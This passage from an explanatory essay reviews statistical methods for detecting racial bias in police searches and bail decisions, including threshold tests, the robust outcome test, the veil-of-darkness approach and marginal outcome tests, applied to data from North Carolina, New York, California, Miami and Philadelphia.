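Each group in each department has three unknowns (average risk, clustering and threshold), but the records give only a search rate and a hit rate. With four races and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that race and department affect the risk distribution separately. For example, if the odds of carrying contraband are 1.5 times as high for one race as for another in one department, they must be 1.5 times as high in every department. A similar rule applies to clustering. This cuts the unknowns for the 400 risk distributions from 800 to 206, and the total to 606, while the 400 thresholds can still vary freely.

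A computer then searches for values that would reproduce the observed rates. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from broad assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. When a department has stopped few drivers of some race, the estimates shift towards the average for other departments. The method gives a range of plausible values for each threshold rather than a single number.

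The test allows officers to be better at distinguishing risk within some groups than others, because clustering can differ by race. If officers had so little information about a group that everyone in it seemed an average risk, the model could represent this as a tightly clustered distribution. But the test assumes that officers' estimates are correct on average, so an officer who overestimates black drivers' risk will appear to have a lower threshold for them, as would a judge who made the same mistake.

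### Traffic stops in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014. They left out the state patrol, which made 47 percent of all stops in the state but only 12 percent of the searches. The thresholds in the table are averages across departments, weighted by the number of stops.

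| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1 percent | 32 percent | 15 percent | 14 to 16 |
| Black | 5.4 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent | 3 to 10 |
| Hispanic | 4.1 percent | 19 percent | 6 percent | 5 to 8 |
| Asian | 1.7 percent | 26 percent | 13 percent | 11 to 16 |

The hit rates for black and white drivers are only three percentage points apart, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half the threshold for white drivers. The estimated threshold for Asian drivers is close to the one for white drivers, although the low hit rate for Asian drivers would suggest bias.

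The simpler benchmark and outcome tests disagreed in 42 of the 100 departments. In 57, officers searched black drivers more often than white drivers and those searches had a lower hit rate, so both tests indicated bias against black drivers. In the remaining department, both indicated bias against white drivers. The threshold test gave lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

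The outcome test and the threshold test disagree in Raleigh, among other places. Officers there searched 4 percent of black drivers and 2 percent of white drivers, and the hit rate was also higher for black drivers, at 16 percent compared with 13 percent. An outcome test would indicate bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimates a threshold of 6 percent for black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers, and attributes the higher hit rate to a small number of high-risk black drivers. It estimates that the share of drivers with a risk above 20 percent is four times as large among black drivers as among white drivers.

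Simoiu and colleagues found signs of these high-risk drivers outside the model. In Raleigh, stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because the officer saw suspected contraband. Such searches turned up contraband 52 percent of the time, far more often than other searches. This is decent evidence for the model's explanation, although it relies on the reasons that officers recorded. The researchers also argue that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops, but this argument is weaker because it assumes the earlier research was right.

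### Thresholds that vary within a department

A department's officers don't all have the same threshold, and one officer may be stricter on some days than on others. Simoiu and colleagues tested whether this could distort the method's results by simulating stops in which the threshold varied at random. The gap between the groups remained even with a standard deviation of five percentage points. That is a large amount of variation, since lowering the threshold for black drivers by five points in every department would more than triple the state's search rate for them. Random errors in officers' risk estimates have the same effect as a randomly varying threshold, so the simulation covers those too. But it used the same amount of variation for every race, so it does not rule out a false gap that arises because officers are less consistent with one group.

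Variation in the threshold is a bigger problem when it is correlated with race, as it was with the judge whose threshold depended on the charge. Officers might, for example, search more readily at night and also stop more black drivers then. The researchers therefore ran the test separately by year, time of day, age and gender. The thresholds changed, but in every case they were lower for black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers.

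The law also sets different standards for different searches. Most require probable cause, but an officer who fears for his safety needs only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, to frisk someone, and officers often search people routinely after an arrest. When the researchers counted only probable-cause searches and tried to exclude people on probation, the thresholds were 40 percent for white drivers, 38 percent for Asian drivers, 21 percent for Hispanic drivers and 8 percent for black drivers. The gap remained, but the threshold rose by 25 points for white drivers and by one point for black drivers, so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size.

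Two other explanations are harder to check. A department might have officers search more readily in heavily policed neighbourhoods, where an additional search takes fewer resources. If stopped black drivers are more likely than other stopped drivers to be in those neighbourhoods, the test will show the effect of the policy as an effect of race. Officers might also apply a lower risk threshold when they suspect something more serious, such as cocaine instead of marijuana, but the records don't include what they suspected.

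Comparing drivers only within the same neighbourhood would not necessarily solve the first problem. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, point out that a department might lower the threshold for searches in neighbourhoods with many minority residents but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. The comparison would then find no bias because it would miss the difference between neighbourhoods. Whether the neighbourhood policy is discriminatory depends on why the department adopted it, which the search records cannot show.

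As a final check, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season. The estimated thresholds barely differed across days and across seasons, as one would hope. This check is fairly easy to pass, because the method is most likely to fail when risk distributions differ, and drivers on Tuesdays and Thursdays probably have similar ones.

### A faster version, tried on New York pedestrians

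The threshold test was slow because beta distributions make the search and hit rates expensive to compute. Pierson and colleagues replaced them with a family that they call discriminant distributions. Suppose a share *φ* of people carry a weapon. Everyone gives off a signal of how suspicious they look, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 for people without a weapon and on *δ* for people with one. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. An officer who sees a signal *x* can then work out the person's risk:

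*r* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *φ*) / *φ*) × exp(−*δx* + *δ*²/2))

A larger *δ* means that officers can tell armed and unarmed people apart more easily. If 5 percent of people carry a weapon and *δ* is 2, someone who looks as suspicious as the average carrier has only a 28 percent chance of being armed, because far more people are unarmed. Since both curves are equally wide, a stronger signal always means a higher risk of being armed, so a threshold on risk is also a threshold on the signal. A computer can then quickly calculate the search and hit rates from areas under bell curves.

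Pierson and colleagues estimated thresholds for the decision to frisk, using 2.7 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2012. The estimation took nearly two hours with beta distributions and under a minute with the new distributions. The two sets of thresholds had a correlation of 0.95, and both were lower for black and Hispanic pedestrians than for white pedestrians.

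This agreement is only partly reassuring. Goel helped develop the threshold test, but he and Gaebler criticize it because its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and the data alone cannot determine the thresholds. Discriminant distributions can closely imitate many beta distributions, so switching from one to the other does not test a very different assumption about risk.

Pierson and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds varied randomly. The gap between the groups again remained, but the estimated thresholds fell steadily as the variation increased. So if real officers are inconsistent, their typical thresholds are probably higher than the estimates.

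The researchers also studied the decision to stop someone, which is harder to analyse because nobody records the people officers walk past. They assumed that officers are equally likely to encounter anyone who lives in a precinct, and took each precinct's racial make-up from the census. For about 723,000 stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, they varied the assumed share of white people from half to double the census figure. The estimated threshold stayed between 5.7 and 6.1 percent for white pedestrians, 1.8 and 2.1 percent for Hispanic pedestrians, and 0.8 and 1.2 percent for black pedestrians. The estimates are stable partly because a wrong guess about who is on the street doesn't change the hit rates, which were much higher for white pedestrians.

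### State patrols across the country

Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, collected records of 63.7 million state patrol stops made in 20 states between 2011 and 2015. Records from nine states were detailed enough for the threshold test and included about 470,000 searches.

| Drivers | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95 percent interval |
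|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28 percent | 20 percent | 19 to 20 |
| Black | 28 percent | 16 percent | 15 to 17 |
| Hispanic | 22 percent | 14 percent | 13 to 14 |

The hit rates also include a few states that the threshold estimates leave out. An outcome test would indicate bias against Hispanic drivers but not against black drivers. The evidence of bias against black drivers comes from the threshold model, in which their hit rate is again due to a small number of high-risk drivers. The evidence of bias against Hispanic drivers therefore depends less on the model's assumptions about the risk distributions.

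The same study looked at Colorado and Washington, which legalized recreational marijuana at the end of 2012. Searches fell sharply for every group, and the number of searches that found nothing fell by 40 percent in the following year. Estimated thresholds were lower for black and Hispanic drivers both before and after legalization. After legalization, thresholds fell somewhat for all groups, though not every drop was statistically significant. The study suggests that officers may have moved on to more serious crimes or had more time for doubtful searches, either of which would make a lower threshold worthwhile. Officers might also have kept searching people who looked likely to have marijuana, without adjusting for legalization, in which case the apparent fall in the threshold would come from officers misjudging risk.

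### When two simple tests agree

Gaebler and Goel found a way to detect a difference in thresholds without specifying the shape of the risk distributions. Their robust outcome test combines the two simple tests. It indicates bias against a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband on them less often.

They prove that this conclusion is correct if the groups' risk distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property. This means that as risk increases, one group's share of the people at each risk level must always rise or always fall. The two invented groups from the bail example have this property. Suppose that they are drivers and that the percentages are their chances of carrying contraband. Group B makes up 40 percent of the drivers with a risk of 10 percent, 50 percent of those with a risk of 20 percent, and 67 percent of those with a risk of 30 percent.

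When the property holds, one group is riskier than the other throughout. If officers also use one threshold for everyone, they will search the riskier group at least as often as the other, and their hit rate for it will be at least as high.

Suppose that officers search group B more often than group A and have a lower hit rate for B. Their threshold for B must then be lower, whichever group is riskier. If B is less risky, a threshold at least as high as A's would lead them to search B no more often than A. If B is riskier, such a threshold would give B a hit rate at least as high as A's. Both results contradict what happened. The benchmark test gives the right answer in the first case and the outcome test in the second, so when the two tests agree, any conclusion they share is correct.

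The table applies the test to groups A and B, with 100 drivers in each.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Searched in A | Searched in B | Hit rate in A | Hit rate in B | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 15 percent | 40 | 60 | 25 percent | 27 percent | Inconclusive |
| 25 percent | 15 percent | 20 | 60 | 30 percent | 27 percent | Bias against B |
| 5 percent | 25 percent | 100 | 40 | 16 percent | 30 percent | Bias against A |
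| 15 percent | 25 percent | 40 | 40 | 25 percent | 30 percent | Inconclusive |

In the bottom row, the officers hold group A to a lower threshold, but the test misses it. Group B is riskier, so moderate bias against A only offsets B's higher search rate. The larger the difference in average risk between the groups, the more bias the test can miss. An inconclusive result does not show that a police department is unbiased. The test also gives only the direction of the gap between thresholds, not its size.

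The property can fail when officers can tell guilty from innocent more easily in one group, because that group then has more people at both ends of the risk scale. An earlier draft of Gaebler and Goel (2024) illustrates this with a bank that lends to anyone who has at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It lends to 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other, with repayment rates of 62 and 67 percent. The robust test would indicate bias against the second group, although the bank uses the same threshold for both. The property also fails in the bottom row of the table of red and blue drivers, because the blue drivers' risks are much more spread out.

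To see how often the property holds in practice, Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions by race for loan applicants, people awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped in New York and law school applicants. It held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with many different pairs of thresholds. The robust test was nearly always right when it indicated bias, while the ordinary outcome test often got the direction wrong. These risk estimates come from recorded information, but the theorem concerns risk as the decision maker sees it. If officers interpret one group's behaviour less accurately than another's, the property could fail for them even if it holds in the records. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which applies the robust test to peer review, checks the property roughly by comparing how much reviewers' scores vary in each group.

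### California's police agencies

Gaebler and Goel applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. A state law requires officers to record details of every stop. They left out stops where officers already knew the person was on parole or probation or had an arrest warrant, and kept only agencies with at least 1,000 stops each of black, Hispanic and white people.

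The test indicated bias against black people in 33 of the 56 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. It was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated bias against white people, compared with black people, in about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel consider this result implausible given earlier research. The theorem provides a better reason to doubt it. Officers in most of those agencies also searched black people more often, as one would expect if black people there had a higher average risk and faced the same threshold.

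The California result could come from a failure of the property, which the researchers could not check there because officers record many details only when they search someone. They rely instead on the property holding approximately for pedestrian stops in New York. This gives some support, but the two populations are clearly different. The researchers think white people were the riskier group among the New York pedestrians, probably because police stopped black and Hispanic people on weaker grounds, and that the reverse is likely in California, where most stops involve vehicles.

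The robust test also helps show how much of the North Carolina evidence depends on the threshold model. Across the state, officers searched black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers, and those searches had lower hit rates, so the robust test would indicate bias against both groups. It would be inconclusive for Asian drivers, and for black drivers in Raleigh.

### Officers who do not follow a threshold

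The proof above assumes that an officer always searches people above the threshold and never searches anyone below it. In the paper's supplement, Gaebler and Goel extend it to officers whose chance of searching someone rises gradually with risk, for example according to

1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*r* − *θ*)))

With *k* at 40 and *θ* at 0.20, an officer searches 12 percent of people with a risk of 0.15, half of those with a risk of 0.20, and 88 percent of those with a risk of 0.25. The larger *k* is, the closer the officer comes to applying a strict threshold. The guarantee still holds for such officers if *k* is the same for both groups, meaning that they respond about equally sharply to risk in each.

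If they don't, the robust test can give the wrong result. Suppose officers, like the judge in an earlier example, use one cutoff for two identical groups but read group A exactly and group B with random errors. They would search 10 people from group A, with a hit rate of 60 percent, and 25 from group B, with a hit rate of 45 percent. The test would wrongly indicate that they hold group B to a lower threshold. Innocent members of group B would be searched more often than those of group A, but more consistent estimates would fix this without any change in the officers' threshold.

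Police stop records usually lack the detail needed to test officers' consistency the way Rambachan and Ludwig tested judges. Where cases reach decision makers almost at random, researchers can instead compare lenient decision makers with strict ones to estimate the outcomes of people at the margin.

### Stops before and after dark

Officers have more difficulty seeing a person's race after dark. The "veil of darkness" test, which Grogger and Ridgeway introduced in 2006, uses this by comparing stops at times of the evening that are light in some seasons and dark in others. If race affects whom officers stop, the racial mix of people stopped should differ between light and dark evenings.

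*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) combines this idea with the faster threshold test. Yuan and Ye used 146,491 New York stops from the evening hours that are light or dark depending on the season. When they applied the ordinary threshold test separately to stops in daylight and in darkness, it gave sharply different risk distributions for people of the same race. This is hard to believe if much the same people are on the street at seven o'clock in May and in November. Their joint version therefore requires each group to have the same risk distribution in daylight and darkness, and a threshold no higher in darkness than in daylight.

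The joint version still gives lower thresholds for minority pedestrians than for white ones, as Pierson and colleagues found. In simulated data for 50 precincts, it detected more of the biased precincts than separate tests, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye attribute the accuracy of the separate tests to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits quirks of its data. This explanation isn't convincing, because they measured accuracy against the true thresholds that generated the data, and overfitting would normally make those estimates worse. Every simulated precinct had a gap of 5 to 15 points in one direction or the other, so the simulation can't be used to measure how often the joint version would report bias where there is none.

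Yuan and Ye's rule about darkness does not imply smaller gaps between groups at night, although they say it does and offer a proof. Suppose two groups have thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50 during the day, and 0.10 and 0.45 at night. Both thresholds are lower at night, but the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.35.

The proof measures disparity by the squared gap between thresholds. It multiplies each group's threshold by its own factor, here 0.25 and 0.90, and is meant to show that the squared gap changes by a factor between the squares of those numbers, so at most 0.81. In fact the squared gap grows by a factor of 12.25. The proof wrongly assumes that the gap shrinks with the thresholds, which is guaranteed only when both fall by the same proportion. If both fell by ten points, from 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.30 and 0.40, the gap would stay the same.

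The rule also fits poorly with the reasoning behind the veil of darkness. Suppose that in daylight officers stop white pedestrians at a risk of 6 percent and black pedestrians at 1 percent, roughly as Pierson and colleagues estimated. If officers could not see race at night, they would have to use one threshold for everyone, perhaps 3 percent. The threshold for black pedestrians would then rise, which the joint version does not allow. Darkness may also hide a bulge in a jacket or a nervous expression, and then officers' risk estimates would change too.

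The New York results do not follow the expected pattern either. Yuan and Ye compared precincts by light pollution, because darkness should matter least where street lighting is strongest. Some brightly lit precincts had much smaller gaps at night, while the darkest precincts showed little or no reduction. Yuan and Ye suggest that police practices differ between day and night for other reasons. They may be right, but the model does not allow thresholds to rise after dark, so its estimates are a poor basis for deciding how officers' treatment of black pedestrians changes at night.

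## Evidence from bail judges who receive similar cases

When a court sends similar defendants to different judges, researchers can measure thresholds more directly than they can from police stops. They study how marginal defendants behave after release. These are people whom a lenient judge releases but a slightly stricter judge would detain, so their risk is close to the judges' thresholds. Comparing their behaviour across races is called a marginal outcome test, because it applies Becker's outcome test only to marginal defendants.

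### Finding the marginal defendant

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 white and 1,000 black defendants, and chance alone decides who goes to which judge.

| | White releases | White rearrests | Black releases | Black rearrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 98 | 600 | 120 |
| Lenient judge | 750 | 118 | 650 | 135 |
| Difference | 50 | 20 | 50 | 15 |

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, the 50 extra white defendants account for 20 extra rearrests, so their average risk is 40 percent. The 50 extra black defendants have an average risk of 30 percent. Each figure lies between the two judges' thresholds for that group. Unless the judges' thresholds are far apart, the ten-point gap means the judges jail black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants.

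Because of infra-marginality, an ordinary outcome test would suggest the opposite, that the strict judge favours black defendants. Police rearrested 20 percent of the black defendants whom the judge released and 14 percent of the white defendants.

With only two judges, the marginal test can fail for a similar reason. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017 draft) gives an example in which one judge releases everyone with a risk below 10 percent and the other releases everyone below 20 percent, whatever their race. If the white defendants between those thresholds all have a risk close to 20 percent and the black defendants a risk close to 10 percent, the test shows a gap of about ten percentage points even though neither judge is biased. Adding judges reduces this error because neighbouring judges' thresholds are then closer together.

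With many judges, researchers estimate how much the rearrest rate among all defendants rises as judges become more lenient, and divide it by the rise in the release rate. Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate. If the release rate for white defendants is 10 percentage points higher under a more lenient group of judges, and the share of all white defendants who are rearrested is 4 points higher, the marginal white defendant has a 40 percent risk of rearrest. The calculation assumes that judges affect rearrests only through their release decisions. It also assumes that stricter judges do not release people whom lenient judges would jail, which is doubtful given how often judges misrank defendants.

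### Miami and Philadelphia

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) applied the test to 256,253 cases from Philadelphia and Miami. In Philadelphia, seven full-time bail judges heard the cases from 2010 to 2014, rotating through morning, afternoon and night shifts. In Miami, 170 trial judges heard the cases from 2006 to 2014, each covering weekend bail hearings once or twice a year. Hearings in most courts last a few minutes, and the judge sees the defendant by video link.

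The researchers measured each judge's leniency from the judge's other cases in the same year, separately for white and black defendants, and compared judges who worked in the same court at similar times. They counted a new arrest before the case ended as misconduct. They estimated the risk of marginal defendants in two ways. The instrumental variables method gives more weight to judges whose leniency changes the outcome for more defendants. The other method fits a smooth curve to the relationship between leniency and rearrests, estimates each judge's marginal risk from its slope, and weights all judges equally.

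| Rearrest rate | White defendants | Black defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal defendants, instrumental variables | 23.6 percent | 1.4 percent | 22.2 points |
| Marginal defendants, equal weight for each judge | 24.9 percent | 1.7 percent | 23.1 points |
| All released defendants | 22.6 percent | 24.5 percent | −1.9 points |

Both methods indicate that judges held black defendants to a lower threshold, while the bottom row would suggest a slight bias against white defendants. The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size, since the 95 percent interval for the instrumental variables estimate runs from about 2 to 42 points. The limited number of judges could add at most 1.1 points of error, which is too little to explain the result.

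The estimates for black defendants do not fit a simple threshold model. If a judge ranks people correctly and releases everyone below a threshold, the marginal defendant must be riskier than the other people the judge releases. But the marginal black defendant had a risk of 1.4 percent, while police rearrested 24.5 percent of all released black defendants. Arnold and colleagues infer that judges agree on releasing many fairly risky black defendants and disagree about safer ones. This means the judges rank black defendants incorrectly, so 1.4 percent should not be read as the risk at which they start to jail them. Some of the 22-point gap may come from this poor ranking rather than from a lower threshold.

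Money bail could also produce a gap if judges overestimated what black defendants could afford. Only 57 percent of defendants with money bail met the conditions for release. But in the corrected results in *Online Appendix* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2020), granting release without money bail raised the chance of getting out by similar amounts for marginal white and marginal black defendants, 49 and 51 percentage points. Misjudging what defendants could afford therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap.

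The study's evidence on missed court dates is weaker. Only the Philadelphia records include them, and the estimated gap was −2.4 points with a standard error of 18.7, so the data are compatible with a large bias in either direction. Differential policing is less of a threat to the main finding, because if it inflates the recorded risk of marginal black defendants, the true gap is larger than the estimate.

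### Stereotypes or dislike

A gap at the margin could come from false beliefs or from dislike. Arnold and colleagues favour the first explanation, specifically stereotypes that exaggerate how dangerous black defendants are.

Their evidence against dislike starts with a comparison of white and black judges. In Miami, white judges released 55.7 percent of white defendants and 53.5 percent of black defendants. Black judges released 55.2 and 53.0 percent, which is the same gap of 2.2 percentage points. The estimated gaps at the margin were also similar, though very imprecise. These similarities are hard to explain if judges simply favour their own race, but the researchers acknowledge that black and white judges could share the same hostility towards black defendants.

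For the stereotypes, they borrow a model by Bordalo and colleagues in which people judge a group by the traits that most distinguish it from another group. Let *π*(*t*, *B*) be the share of black defendants at risk level *t*, and *π*(*t*, *W*) the share of white defendants. The judge believes that the share of black defendants at that level is proportional to

*π*(*t*, *B*) × (*π*(*t*, *B*) / *π*(*t*, *W*))^*θ*

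Here *θ* measures the strength of the stereotype and is unrelated to the threshold *θ*(*v*, *z*). When *θ* is zero, beliefs are accurate. In the earlier example, 40 percent of group B had a risk of 30 percent, compared with 20 percent of group A. A judge with a *θ* of 1 would believe that 63 percent of group B had that risk, and would estimate the group's average risk at 24 percent instead of 20.

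In the court data, black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be in the riskiest 5 percent. If judges had applied the threshold they used for white defendants to accurate forecasts, they would have released 70.8 percent of black defendants, but they released 68.8 percent. A *θ* of 1.9 explains the difference by raising the average risk that judges attribute to black defendants from 23.5 to 28.8 percent.

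This calculation shows that a moderate stereotype could explain the release rates, but it doesn't show that judges held one. The researchers chose *θ* to match the release rate, and a slightly lower threshold for black defendants would match it just as well. They add that they detected no bias against Hispanic defendants, whose risks are distributed much like those of other white defendants. That fits the stereotype model, but the estimate has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way.

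Their last argument is that false beliefs should fade with experience, because judges learn about their mistakes when released defendants come back to court. There is no obvious reason for dislike to fade in the same way. The gap was about 25 points among Miami's part-time judges, while the researchers found no significant gap among Philadelphia's full-time judges. Within Miami, the gap was 48.7 points for judges with an average of 2.5 years in the bail system, and not significantly different from zero for those with an average of 9.5 years.

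These estimated differences are large, but each has a wide margin of error. With the instrumental variables method, a difference as big as the one between the two cities would arise by chance about a third of the time if there were no true difference. For the comparison by experience within Miami, the figure is about a fifth. Philadelphia also has only seven judges, which could cause an error of up to 16 points there. The evidence is compatible with stereotypes that fade with experience, but it would not persuade someone who already believed that the bias came from dislike.

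### Equal conduct, unequal release in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, asked the broader question of whether judges in New York City release white defendants more often than black defendants who would behave the same way. Such a difference is called disparate impact, a term from American civil rights law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement applied to everyone, but it excluded many black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job. By analogy, a bail judge's legitimate concern is whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so a racial difference in release rates among defendants who would behave the same way counts as disparate impact, whatever the judge intended.

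Different thresholds or accurate statistical discrimination can cause disparate impact. A judge who does not consider race may also cause it by relying on arrest records, if the police arrest black people more readily. A measure of disparate impact therefore captures more than a gap between *θ*(*v*, 0) and *θ*(*v*, 1).

The data cover 595,186 cases before 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 points among cases from the same court and time. To find out how much of the gap remains among defendants who would behave the same way if released, the researchers needed to know how many of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

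The analysis required only the average risk of misconduct for each race, not the risk for each defendant. Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest. The averages can be estimated with the same extrapolation that Angelova and colleagues used, which extends the pattern across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The estimated average risk was 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for black defendants.

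A rough calculation with the citywide averages shows how the method works. The table scales each group to 1,000 defendants.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released and misbehaved | 204 | 231 |
| Would misbehave if all went free | 346 | 436 |
| Would behave if all went free | 654 | 564 |
| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 59 percent | 53 percent |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 86 percent | 82 percent |

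Of the 1,000 white defendants, 654 would have behaved if released. Judges released 767, of whom 563 behaved, so they released 86 percent of the white defendants who would have behaved. The same calculation gives 82 percent for black defendants. The racial difference in release rates is about 4 points among defendants who would behave and 6 points among those who would not. The average difference, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, is a little under 5 points.

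After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues estimate a disparate impact of 4.2 percentage points, which is 62 percent of the 6.8-point difference in release rates. The rest reflects the higher average risk of black defendants. With two simpler ways of extending the pattern across judges, the share is 79 percent. Judges could eliminate the disparity by releasing roughly 2,600 more black defendants a year.

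The result depends on the two estimates of average risk, because nobody observes how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The estimates would have to be badly wrong to overturn it. If average white risk is 34.6 percent, average black risk would have to be 51.6 percent for disparate impact to vanish. The highest it could be is 53.6 percent, if every jailed black defendant would have misbehaved. The researchers also used judges who released about 90 percent of defendants to calculate the possible range without extending the pattern, and found that disparate impact must lie between 4 and 7 points.

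The estimate was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, the one risk that New York judges could legally consider, and when they compared release without money bail with all other outcomes. It was larger, at 11.2 points, when they compared non-Hispanic white defendants with all black and Hispanic defendants. The cities, the measures or chance may explain why this differs from the Hispanic result in Miami and Philadelphia.

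Adjusting for charges and criminal records reduced the 4.2-point gap by 17 percent. An analyst who routinely made that adjustment would miss some of the unequal treatment, because part of it affects black defendants through their charges and records. Estimates by type of offence ranged from 1.0 point for property crimes to 10.7 points for violent crimes, though the latter estimate is imprecise.

### Which judges treat defendants differently

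The average disparity of 4.2 points in New York mostly reflects a pattern shared by most judges, rather than a few extreme ones. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87 percent of judges released white defendants more often than black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The standard deviation across judges was 3.7 points, so a judge one standard deviation above the average had a disparity of about 8 points, and a judge one below it had almost none.

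These differences persisted, as estimates from the first half of a judge's cases predicted those from the second half. Disparate impact was lower among judges who were more lenient, who heard a larger share of cases with black defendants, or who were newly appointed.

The last of these findings fits poorly with the idea that racial stereotypes fade with experience. New judges in New York also showed less bias at the margin, and average disparate impact was somewhat higher in the second half of judges' caseloads. The two cities differ in many ways, and new judges are not the same as part-time judges. But the New York sample is larger and has many more full caseloads, so its results considerably weaken the argument about experience from Miami.

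### Thresholds, average risk and unclear signals

Judges could produce a disparate impact of 4.2 points even if they used the same threshold for every racial group. To separate the possible causes, the New York researchers built a model in which each judge combines a noisy signal of the defendant's risk with the average risk in the defendant's racial group, as in Ash and Marangon's model. The judge's threshold and the signal's precision can both vary by judge and by the defendant's race.

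Court records alone cannot determine all these quantities. For each race, the records provide a release rate and a misconduct rate among released defendants for each of the 268 judges, or 536 numbers in total. But there are 537 unknowns, because each judge has a threshold and a precision, and the group has an average risk. The researchers therefore assumed that thresholds and precision, after suitable transformations, follow bell-shaped distributions across judges. The model is hierarchical because they estimated the averages and spreads of those distributions instead of treating each judge separately.

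The model estimates that the average risk of marginal defendants is 65.1 percent for white defendants and 57.6 percent for black defendants. The gap is 7.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.8. Judges therefore appear to have jailed black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants, although the data are also compatible with a gap close to zero. The estimate from Miami and Philadelphia is three times as large, but so imprecise that the two studies do not contradict each other.

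The judges' signals were about 30 percent less precise for black defendants. This is evidence that judges predict risk more accurately for one group than the other, which Ash and Marangon's sentencing data left unclear. The difference in precision is inferred from how misconduct rises with leniency, so it depends on the model being right. Precision also varied between judges for defendants of the same race, contrary to the assumption that all judges predict equally well. Judges with more precise signals tended to accept a higher risk before jailing someone.

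Arnold and colleagues then simulated how disparate impact would change if they removed some of these differences. They could do so by changing how judges treat either black or white defendants. Negative numbers mean that white defendants fare worse.

| | Changing the treatment of black defendants | Changing the treatment of white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges as estimated | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
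| Equal thresholds | −4.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Equal thresholds and equal precision | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |

Equal thresholds would reverse the disadvantage of black defendants. Imprecise signals helped them because average risk in New York was well below the threshold, just as poor information helped the invented group B at a cutoff of 40 percent.

If judges also assessed risk equally well in both groups, a disparity against black defendants would return, caused only by black defendants' higher average risk. Judges who use that average as a clue, even accurately, give black defendants who would have behaved a higher risk estimate than defendants in the other group who would also have behaved.

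The causes do not each account for a fixed share of the 4.7 points, because they partly cancel out and the effect of equalizing thresholds depends on whether judges become more lenient with black defendants or stricter with white ones. But the simulation does show that a judge with equal thresholds can still have different release rates for black and white defendants who would behave the same way. The reverse is also possible, since simulated race-specific release quotas that removed disparate impact still left a gap of 1.3 to 3.9 points between marginal white and marginal black defendants.

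### When judges care about something else

The marginal outcome test assumes that the outcome researchers measure is closely linked to the reason for the decision. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy examine what happens when that link is weak in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (2020; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024). They represent a judge's decision with a Roy model, named after the economist Andrew Roy, who studied how workers choose occupations.

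In the simplest Roy model, a worker chooses between jobs only by which pays more. The equivalent judge considers only the risk of misconduct and compares it with a fixed threshold. In an extended Roy model, the threshold can also depend on characteristics that the researcher can see, such as race or the current charge. In a generalized Roy model, the threshold can also depend on things the researcher cannot see, such as whether the defendant cares for a sick parent.

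In an extended model, the researcher can compare marginal white and black defendants who have the same charge and record. If race is the only remaining influence on the threshold, a gap in risk between them reveals bias. This comparison can fail in a generalized model, because marginal defendants of different races may also differ in unrecorded characteristics.

The earlier example of a judge who used one threshold for felonies and another for misdemeanours showed how a racial gap can appear without racial bias. Unrecorded characteristics can also make a real bias appear to run in the opposite direction. Suppose a judge jails white defendants without children when their risk reaches 30 percent and white parents when it reaches 50 percent. For black defendants, the thresholds are 25 and 45 percent, so the judge is harsher on them in both cases. Suppose also that 40 percent of marginal white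 defendants and 80 percent of marginal black defendants are parents. The average marginal risk is then 38 percent for white defendants and 41 percent for black defendants. A researcher who does not know which defendants have children would conclude that the judge is biased against white defendants.

The criticism applied directly to the Miami and Philadelphia study. Under the study's original definition, a judge was biased if the judge set a lower threshold for a black defendant than for an otherwise identical white one. But its test compared marginal defendants who might not be identical. In their 2020 correction, Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that their definition had been "insufficiently precise" and credited the paper by Canay and colleagues for helping them realize this. The new definition concerns thresholds "at the margin" and no longer requires the two defendants to be alike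 in other ways.

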